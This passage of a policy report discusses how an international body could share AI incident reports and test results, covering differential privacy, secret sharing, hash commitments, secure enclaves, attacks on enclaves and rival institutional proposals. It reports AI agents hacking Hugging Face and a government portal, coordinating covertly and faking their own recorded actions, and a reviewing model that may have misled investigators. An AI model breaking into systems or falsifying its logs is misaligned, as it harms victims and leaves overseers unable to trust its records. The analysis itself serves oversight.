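The usual way to meet the standard for a single number is the Laplace mechanism. The body first works out the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one firm's data could change the true figure. It then draws a random number x from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε and adds it to the true figure. The density of that distribution is:

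(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b)

One firm can shift the true figure by at most Δ. This changes the probability density at any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε because b = Δ/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε.

| Published figure | Sensitivity | ε | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of the noise falls within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms affected | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | ±3 |
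| Number of firms affected | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | ±0.6 |
| Total incidents, up to 20 per firm | 20 | 1 | 28 | ±60 |

With six firms, the number affected must be between zero and six. If the true count is three, noise of up to three in either direction covers every possible answer, so readers would learn very little. The total number of incidents would be even less informative, since a true figure of 30 could come out as 70 or as a negative number. Raising ε to 5 makes the count accurate, but it also raises the factor to 148, and a reader who started at 50% could become 99% sure about a particular firm.

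Repeated releases also weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Four quarterly counts at ε = 1 bring the year's total to ε = 4, which corresponds to a factor of about 55 (e⁴).

The noise distorts the result little when there are many contributors. If 60 of 400 hospitals reported a failure of an AI system, an error of one or two would hardly matter. It would matter even less for OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 users a week show signs of serious mental distress. But noise of that size would protect only the individual users and would hide nothing about OpenAI.

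The body would still hold the true figures, so differential privacy can't reassure a developer that distrusts the body itself.

### Adding up split numbers

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing their data to each other or anyone else. Suppose firms A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents and want to know only the total. Each firm splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum equal its true figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

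| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 31 | 58 | 15 | 104 | 04 |
| B's figure | 82 | 9 | 16 | 107 | 07 |
| C's figure | 45 | 20 | 37 | 102 | 02 |
| Total each firm announces (last two digits) | 58 | 87 | 68 | 213 | 13 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and announces the last two digits. The three announcements add up to 213, and the last two digits of that sum give the total number of incidents, 13. Firm A has seen an 82 from B and a 45 from C, which are random numbers. It can subtract its own 4 from the total and learn that the other two had nine incidents between them, but it can't tell whether they had seven and two or nine and none.

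With two firms, the method is useless. If A had 4 incidents and the total is 11, A knows that B had 7, and B can work out A's figure in the same way. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the total itself reveals the other firm's figure. For the same reason, A and B could find C's figure in the three-firm sum by sharing their own. In a sum of six firms, five would have to collude to find the sixth firm's figure.

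Because the body would never hold the individual figures, hackers couldn't steal them from it, but the body couldn't check them either. If a firm with seven incidents entered zero, the total would be wrong, whereas staff at an ordinary clearing house could compare the number with the firm's earlier reports.

Governments have some experience with such methods. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing private data, has supported the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy in joint analyses. Adding numbers this way takes little computation, but running a large AI model on split data would take vastly more. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes such techniques as expensive and esoteric.

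### Proving that a report has not changed

Sometimes a developer is willing to show a full report only later, for instance once a flaw has a fix. In the meantime, it can use a cryptographic hash to commit to the text. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string.

1. The developer writes its report and picks a long random number.
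2. It computes the hash of the two together and sends only the hash to the international body, which records the time.
3. When it is ready, it releases the report and the random number.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

A match shows that the report existed in this exact form when the hash arrived, as long as nobody has broken the hash function. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if a developer committed to a count between 0 and 20, a rival could hash all 21 possibilities and see which matched.

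If OpenAI had sent a hash of its internal report in August, weeks before it told Australia about the Medicare breach, Australian officials could later have checked whether the report had been changed since, but they could not have learned from the hash that their portal had a security flaw.

A match between a report and its earlier commitment also doesn't show that the report is true. A developer could commit to both a frank version and a flattering one, then reveal whichever suited it. The body could prevent this by numbering the commitments for each incident and requiring the developer to open all of them.

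Computer logs have the same weakness, because a person or an AI agent may falsify them before the developer computes the hash. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, found that agents had faked some of their own recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. All the fakes found were small experiments, but a hash computed afterwards would not have exposed them.

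### Sending the question to the data

An outsider can also send a question to the company that holds the data and receive only the answer. OpenMined tried this in 2023 with the video platform Dailymotion, as part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content online. In Beers and Toner's account, Dailymotion put data about its video recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data in the same format. The researchers used the invented data to write their code, then submitted it with an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers learned that the company's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, without seeing the underlying records.

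For AI incidents, a similar arrangement could let a government ask every major developer to search its agents' logs for unexpected visits to that country's official websites. Anthropic gave Australia this kind of answer in October 2026, and a standing procedure would let smaller countries ask too.

The government would have to trust that the developer had searched all its logs. It would also need the developer's consent, since in all the deployments that Beers and Toner studied, owners could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to answer important questions. Illinois has taken a step towards this with a law that requires large developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

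Dailymotion could read the researchers' question, which was harmless in that case. But a government that tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon may not want to show its questions to anyone. If a developer sees the questions, they could also end up in the training data, and later scores would mean less. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for private testing protect the model's owner and neglect the evaluator's secrets.

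### Testing a model inside a sealed machine

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a computer, or part of one, whose chip encrypts everything in its working memory so that even the company that operates the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. Before sending any data, outsiders can check that this hash matches the one they expect, a step called attestation.

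Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to test a model that the evaluator can't see with questions that the developer can't see:

1. One of them rents and starts the machine. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no other privileges.
2. Both check the signed hash of the software.
3. Both upload their code, and the developer adds the model and the evaluator adds the questions, all encrypted.
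4. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, but those parts may use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that could send data out.
5. The machine runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it, and shuts down.

OpenMined has run two pilots with AI developers. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the first.

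| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | Britain's AI security institute | AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and separately Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with its weights secret |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset, as a stand-in | AVERI: unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark; Singapore: its own questions about harmful content in the local context |
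| Machine | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Main gap in secrecy or checking | The evaluator could see the model's architecture | AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code |

The first pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on one call, they took 28 minutes to write, approve and run it. Moving the files and computing the result took only 71 seconds of that.

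The second pilot, which Google announced in August 2026, protected real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. Singapore's test is the more interesting one for an international body because a foreign government's institute tested an American company's model without revealing its questions. But Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model that Google had released the year before, so the pilot doesn't show that a developer would allow such a test of its best unreleased model.

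MINT reports that AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. The collaboration did not publish a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but nothing about how safe the model is. An international body would have to agree in advance on who receives the result, or it could end up with a well-protected test whose result only the developer knows.

The computing adds little cost. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, puts the slowdown at less than 5%. People's time costs more, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Developing the software is also expensive. The foundation Good Ventures lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves and frontier model evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

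An enclave by itself can't show that the tested model is the one the developer sells, because the developer could upload a more cautious version. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with hashes. Its enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. When someone later uses the model inside another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the record.

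Their prototype shows that the method is possible but slow on older equipment. It ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used did not support the graphics chips that normally run AI models. According to the paper's price table, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), almost 50 times the 12 cents for a graphics chip. The paper's summary gives a lower figure of 21.7 times, which leaves out the cost of the enclave. The team also had to compress the model, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 51%. They expect suitable graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times.

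### Who runs the machine?

Enclaves protect secrets less well against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a secret key and forge attestations, so a machine without any protection could pass as a secure one. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their chips' protections and leave users to choose an operator they trust. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic for now.

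Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret of one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

This matters for the Google pilot because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's control of the verification service increases the trust evaluators must place in it. They also say that outsiders can't fully rebuild the machine's operating system to check it, and that the pilot left some of Google's own code uninspected. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the questions, but AVERI relied on Google's good faith more than the term "double-blind" implies.

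The 2024 pilot was better in this respect because Microsoft, which ran the machine, was neither the developer nor the evaluator. An international body could require an operator that both sides trust, or could itself guard the machine. Running the same test on several makers' chips would make a result harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also weakens secrecy, because one compromised chip would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

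Despite these problems, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of hardware protection as the fourth most important priority for AI security. It is probably good enough for many tests of released models. Both sides would have more reason to worry about who can open the server if it held an unreleased model or a set of questions about biological weapons.

### Sending people instead

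Evaluators can also go to the developer, study the data there and take away only what both sides have agreed on. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI is the most detailed recent example. Three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents, including their private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

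OpenAI set limits on what they could study and publish:

- The two sides agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July 2026. These left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.
- The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.
- OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than 100.

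In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticized these limits and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air accident investigators have. But unlike an enclave, the investigators could notice gaps in the data and ask for more. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI used a broader search and provided almost 1,200, some of which they already had.

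They then tested the new set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each came from. METR concludes that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. An international body could use the same check whenever a developer chooses which records to show.

Visits also have weaknesses. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on a small scale. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

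According to MINT, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggests that outside assessors work on the developer's own computers, with limits on how much data can leave them. This prevents bulk copying, but assessors could still remember a good idea they saw and take it with them.

### What the methods suit

For statistics about a handful of developers, computing on split data is the best choice, as long as at least three firms take part and the body publishes only a few totals. Adding noise works better for figures with hundreds of contributors, such as hospitals or schools that use AI systems.

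Test results suit enclaves well, because the useful output is a small table of scores and the sensitive inputs can stay inside. The body should publish the scores with the test conditions and a hash of the model, so that members know which version was tested. If a result is surprising or disputed, visiting evaluators can investigate why.

After a serious incident, people need an account they can read. The victim has to know which server an agent entered, which files it opened and whether a password leaked, and the other methods hide these details. An agency can't work out what to switch off from a count of affected firms or a score from an enclave.

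Most of these methods also work only for questions that somebody has thought to ask, and serious incidents are often serious because nobody expected them. Before the summer of 2026, few governments would have asked a developer whether 1,200 of its agents were using a software store as a message board. Even the investigators who had the transcripts misunderstood some of them at first. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

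Methods that keep the data hidden from members can still help a body decide where it needs a full account. If a search of a developer's logs shows that the developer's agents entered government servers in four countries, the body knows which governments need a report they can read.

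## Which body could do this, and would the leading AI states take part?

During 2026, governments, companies and scientists proposed several organisations that could run whatever mix of reports, alerts and sealed tests the members of an international body agree on. No group of governments has yet given any of them the job. Companies in the United States and China hold most of the data, and neither country signed the main call for a new institution.

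### The proposals

| Proposal | Who backs it | What it would do with incident reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Non-binding statement |
| Scientists' letter | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | Companies report containment failures to a new body, which eventually publishes them | Open letter |
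| International technical standards | OpenAI | National institutes agree on severity levels and reporting thresholds | Policy proposal |
| Manchester Compact | British government | Developers report incidents quickly | Aim for the G20 summit in November 2027 |
| Technology stability board | Canadian government | The board has a mechanism for reporting incidents | Talks with allies |
| US–China reporting system | An undated policy memo | The two governments notify each other within 48 hours | Idea |
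| IAEA-style agency | Norway's prime minister; various researchers | Varies; mainly standards and verification | Idea |

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The US, China and Britain were not among the signatories, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The list of signatories published at the launch included only five of the Network's ten members.

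Sharing incident reports is a separate demand in the text, addressed to governments and regional organisations, so the signatories could start sharing among themselves without waiting for the UN.

The scientists' letter, published three weeks later, covers fewer risks but asks for more. It concerns models capable of cyberattacks and recommends that every security incident involving a containment failure be reported to the new body and eventually made public (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Companies would report directly to the body (UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*). The proposal would probably cover Anthropic's visa applications, which most reporting laws don't cover, but it would leave out deepfakes and harm to chatbot users' mental health.

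Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with two of the signatories, did not sign. According to Report, he argues that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. The letter partly supports this view, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But aviation's reporting systems collect engineering failures, so LeCun's point weakens the case for alarm more than the case for a registry.

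OpenAI proposed international standards on 21 September, shortly before Sam Altman spoke at the UN (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). It wants the US to lead and AI institutes in countries such as India, Japan, Britain and Germany to agree on common measures. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release. OpenAI has an obvious interest in facing one set of light rules rather than dozens of heavier ones. It also seems to have drafted the proposal with Washington's objections in mind, which may make the proposal easier to adopt.

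Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, under which developers would be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham is also offering other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 would adopt the compact at its summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026)).

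According to Enikos' Greek summary of a Politico report (2026), few people know what form the compact will take. One person familiar with the discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing". Britain will probably begin with private talks and avoid a big announcement in Miami.

Canada's proposed technology stability board would copy the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said the board was urgently needed but would not say whether it was going ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

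The most specific plan for the two leading AI states is a short memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*. Each government would report an incident that did any of the following:

- killed or seriously harmed more than one person
- cost more than $200,000
- seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour

The report would summarize the model and cover the nature of the failure, whether anyone had contained it, its effects and the next steps. It would go through national institutions in both countries and be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

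The financial threshold is $200,000, compared with the $1 billion that California uses for catastrophic risk, so the system would pick up moderate harm. But the 48-hour deadline runs from the incident itself and could pass before a developer knows what happened. OpenAI needed weeks to discover what its agent had done in Australia. The memo also proposes that developers from both countries review the reports together, which would show companies their closest rivals' failures. Government testers would be safer reviewers.

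An open letter had already proposed a treaty in October 2023 that would limit computing power and set up a compliance commission similar to the IAEA (PRWeb, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an IAEA for AI could grow out of the Network in stages. The institutes would first run evaluations together, then agree on safeguards, then monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. Countries would have a strong reason to join because only those that complied could import the most advanced chips.

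### How the candidates compare

A "new agency" could mean an organisation founded by treaty or a looser board like Canada's. The table lists them separately because they differ so much in speed.

| Candidate | Access to data | Technical skill | Ability to keep secrets | Membership | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Network | Fair: some members test unreleased models, but none has to share the results | Strong | Weak: no common secrecy law or legal immunity | Ten now, including the US; no China | Months |
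| OECD | Weak: mostly public or voluntary information | Strong on formats, weak on testing | Good: legal immunity and experience with confidential government data | 38 countries, including the US; no China | Months for a format, longer for a secure hub |
| UN body | Weak | Fair: a scientific panel, but no testing laboratory | Immunity, but many potential recipients | Up to 193 countries | Probably years |
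| Agency founded by treaty | Could be the best, if the treaty requires reports | Has to recruit | Could be the best | Whoever ratifies | Years |
| Board without a treaty | Depends on what members bring | Borrows from national institutes | Fair: relies on members' laws | Flexible | Months to a year |
| Industry-run centre | Best | Strong | Good between companies, untested with governments | Leading Western developers | Months |
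| Bilateral channels | Good, if one side has the data | Varies | Good | Two at a time | Weeks or months each |

The Network has the most expertise of the candidate bodies, because its members include the government teams that know most about testing advanced models. It could also start quickly. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluations at the institutes' July meeting, and its technology secretary said in April that many countries wanted to learn from its institute (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

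The Network's problem is its mandate. Governments at the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, shared an ambition to pass evaluation results to other countries "where relevant", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Three years later, the members still mostly exchange methods. To handle incident reports, they would need at least a small permanent staff and a written agreement on secrecy.

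Unlike the Network, the OECD has a legal identity, a secretariat and the best-developed incident format. The US is already a member. But the OECD knows little about what happens inside AI companies. Its incident monitor relies on public sources, and software writes some of the entries. In September 2025, the monitor logged a public warning by scientists about future AI as an incident or hazard, with an AI-generated summary (*Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation*, 2025). This is harmless in a public database, but a confidential service would need analysts who can distinguish warnings from actual events.

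The OECD can move faster than its reputation suggests. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, points out that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That agency is a useful model because it is autonomous within the OECD family, and its founding agreement set up a system for collecting information from oil companies. An AI unit could use the same arrangement, with the OECD providing the legal framework and the institutes providing the experts. Some Network members, such as Kenya and Singapore, don't belong to the OECD, so the unit's founding agreement would have to admit them.

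A UN body would have the strongest claim to speak for everyone. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief in September, and Secretary-General António Guterres has invited AI companies and institutes to engage with it (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). The panel can assess evidence, but it is poorly suited to handling unreleased test results because its work is meant for all governments. The Security Council would be no better a host. IPS Journal notes that the Council's mandate covers only peace and security, and that several members told it not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The US and China can also each veto its decisions.

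An agency founded by treaty could score highest on data and secrecy, because its members could accept binding duties on both. But it would be slow to set up. The US proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and the agency opened in 1957, which was fast for a treaty. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that much time. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades.

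A board can start much sooner. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, months after Lehman Brothers failed, by enlarging an existing forum. Its charter imposes no legal obligations, and both the US and China are members. A technology stability board set up in the same way could agree on formats and contact points within a year. It would still depend on each member's laws to get data and keep it secret.

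An industry-run centre would be closest to the data. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already works between six companies, and governments could join for selected topics. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something more formal, a standards body that AI companies would pay for and the US government would oversee. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Most of the board would be independent experts.

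Industry funding would make such a centre quick to build but harder for other governments to trust, especially when it had to decide whether a failure at one of its funders was serious. Combining industry money with other sources would help. In 2024 a group of leading scientists proposed global AI safety and verification funds paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies (Fortune (2024)). The centre would also do little about Chinese models. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how a body tied to the US would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

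Bilateral channels are the easiest to set up, and Britain has been adding them. Its renewed partnership with Canada provides for sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026)). The two countries will also explore coordinated evaluations. A similar agreement with Australia covers information on what advanced models can do (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

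Ministers signed the Australian agreement on 25 May 2026, less than four weeks before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The agreement made no apparent difference, because a channel for sharing information is only useful if one side has that information, and what Australia needed was in OpenAI's logs.

Bilateral channels also multiply quickly. If every pair of n countries needs its own agreement, the total is:

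n(n − 1)/2

If every pair of countries needs its own agreement to share information, ten countries need 45 agreements, twenty need 190, and all 193 UN members would need 18,528. With a central body, each country needs only one. Under separate agreements, originator control, which requires the sender's consent before information is passed on, may also stop Britain from sharing an American warning with Canada or Australia. A shared agreement could allow Britain to do so.

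On these tests, the enlarged Network is the strongest candidate for handling evaluation results, and a partnership between the Network and the OECD is the strongest for incident reports. Industry and bilateral channels can feed information into either. A 2024 workshop on a related problem also favored dividing the work. Its report, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), concluded that no single institution or process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks.

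### A trusted club or every country?

The strongest argument for a small club is that it could handle sensitive information. Companies and governments will share details of an unpatched flaw with five partners they know, but are unlikely to share them with all 193 UN member states. The club's members would have similar skills, could meet often, and could expel anyone who leaked. A club can also start work before there is a global agreement.

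The best argument for universal membership is that AI agents can also operate in countries outside a club. An agent looking for data may enter a server in Moldova as easily as one in Germany. Moldova's president and the leaders of Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control. These countries are less able to detect a breach themselves, so they would gain more from a warning. They may also join a rival club if this one excludes them.

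The choice is less stark if countries can join the body without seeing everything it holds. Every country could name a contact point and receive alerts, while a smaller group exchanged technical details. Deciding who belongs to the smaller group would still be politically sensitive, but published conditions would be fairer than an invitation from the founders. A country might qualify by passing a secrecy law, barring regulators from using the data as evidence, and employing people who can understand the data.

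The G20 is a middle option. It includes the US and China, and its members account for 85% of the world's economy and two-thirds of its population, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. But Singapore, which has done as much as any government to promote incident sharing, is not a member, and neither are Norway and Kenya. A compact agreed at the UK-hosted G20 in Manchester would need to let non-members join.

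### Voluntary or mandatory?

An international body can get started with voluntary sharing because no parliament has to pass a law first. The US can take part without accepting regulation, and people who choose to report a near miss are likely to be more candid than those who are required to. The exchanges between Frontier Model Forum members all began as voluntary arrangements.

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that companies with the most to hide report the least under a voluntary system. A voluntary system also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. If OpenAI reports ten failures and a competitor reports none, the competitor may look safer to customers and investors. Requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage, which may be why OpenAI told the Australian parliament that it would support mandatory reporting.

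A national law can require companies to report to their own government, and a separate agreement can require governments to tell each other. Requiring companies to report is more valuable because the information starts with them. Between governments, a duty limited to incidents that have reached another country's systems would be a reasonable start. It would require little beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic have already said they will do for victims, and sharing evaluation results would remain voluntary.

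The European Union places the strongest reporting duty on companies, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the call for shared incident reporting. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. That may be true inside the Union, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to warn anyone outside it.

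### Straight from the company, or through its government?

Direct reporting is faster because the engineer who finds the breach can contact the victim and the international body on the same day. It also prevents a home government from quietly withholding the report. The scientists' letter proposes this approach, which would suit a case like Australia's, where the US government had no need to be involved.

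Reports sent through governments are more reliable in other ways. A government can demand missing records, check a company's account against intelligence and combine reports from several firms. It can also remove details that would endanger national security, which makes it more willing to share the rest. The US–China memo uses this route, and it's hard to imagine either country letting its companies report directly to a body that included the other.

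Companies are also unlikely to defy their home government. Britain's institute had dealt directly with OpenAI and Anthropic for several years, but this did not protect its access when the White House reportedly asked them to hold back new models from it. A direct channel for sensitive information therefore works only if the company's home government tolerates it.

If companies report in stages, they can send the first warning straight to the victim's country, with a copy to their home government, and send the fuller account through governments. A time limit on the home government's review, say five days, would prevent that government from blocking the report by delaying it.

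### Washington's objections

President Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" for AI in the same week that other leaders presented the Call for Control (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His administration had been making similar statements for a year. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the US rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI and favoured national sovereignty over bureaucratic management. In January 2026 the US also left the World Health Organization, which runs one of the closest precedents for an AI reporting system.

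The US has a serious argument against worldwide rules. American companies build most of the leading models, so the US would carry most of the burden, while countries that build none would have most of the votes. International organisations are also slow, and their slow rule-making could hold back American developers without binding Chinese ones.

The administration has some reason to suspect that sharing information through a clearing house would lead to regulation, even though the clearing house itself would not regulate. The Call for Control includes shared incident reports alongside verification and capability thresholds. Canada's board would evaluate models as well as receive reports, and the scientists want the registry's host to set containment standards too. Any government that wants American participation should propose only information sharing, with a founding agreement that rules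 out licensing and inspections.

Which country makes the offer may matter too. Canada pulled out of trade talks with the US in August, which makes it an awkward sponsor. Britain has better relations with Washington. OpenAI's idea that the US should lead might win agreement most easily, though other countries would want some protection in case the US changed its mind.

The US withdrew from the OECD's agreement on a minimum corporate tax as soon as Trump returned to office, according to IPS Journal. An AI body should therefore assume that a member may leave. Its agreement could require departing states to keep protecting the information they had received, just as inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons remain bound by secrecy after they resign.

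The US does take part in some international arrangements. It belongs to the Network and the OECD, and it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. These arrangements are technical or involve few countries, and none lets a foreign majority decide what American companies may do. The US would probably not accept anything beyond this at present.

### China's position

China prefers almost the opposite format. Its official policy since 2023 has been that all countries should have an equal right to develop and govern AI, with the UN as the main forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China's action plan, published at the same time, supports sharing information about AI threats and building ways to respond to emergencies, but does not specify what Chinese companies would have to disclose.

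The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 gives a more detailed idea of what Chinese experts might support. It suggests making existing rules, test results, incident classifications and emergency procedures compatible while different systems of government coexist, and recommends starting with controlled pilots. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the contributors. The report states that it does not represent the position of any country, so it shows only that such ideas are acceptable in Chinese technical circles. Zeng Yi, one of the report's leaders, signed the 2023 letter calling for an IAEA-style commission.

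Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further in public. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed a statement on AI-driven attacks in London with Yoshua Bengio and others. It warned that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year, and asked countries to work together to prevent such attacks (Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). Scientists can show their government where a technical agreement is possible, although they can't commit it to one.

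The US would be most comfortable in a small group that it leads, while China wants a universal one in which no country leads. Both belong to the Financial Stability Board, which shows that they can work in the same technical body when its obligations are light. Belfield's incentive, making access to chips depend on membership, would be much harder to use. Beijing would see this as an extension of American export controls, and it would give China another reason to rely on its own chips.

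Chinese developers' preference for open models could also leave them with little to report, even if they cooperate fully. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, believes security comes from broad access to AI. But a company that lets anyone download its model has no logs of what most users do with it. The international body would then depend on reports from victims and from the companies that host the model.

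### What would the US or China gain?

States without leading developers have the simplest reasons to join, because they would receive far more reports than they sent. In return, they could share information from victims of incidents, who have server logs and know about costs and consequences that the developer can't see. Some countries also have testing skills, and large buyers such as national governments could require AI companies, by contract, to report incidents.

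A state that holds most of the data may expect to give more than it receives from the same exchange. Its main gain would be early warning from abroad. An American model that helps criminals attack a Brazilian bank may help them attack an American one the next week, and Brazil will see the first attack. Likewise, when Americans download a Chinese model, the United States may see it misused before China does.

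A second benefit would be simpler reporting requirements for its companies. If an AI agent entered servers in twenty countries, its developer might have to complete twenty forms with different definitions and deadlines. The countries would get better information overall from one agreed form with a few national additions. OpenAI makes this argument for standards, and the argument should appeal to an administration that dislikes regulatory burdens.

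Sharing could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The US–China memo warns that one country might mistake a small AI failure for a deliberate attack by the other. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want Beijing to learn from a trusted source within hours that it was an accident.

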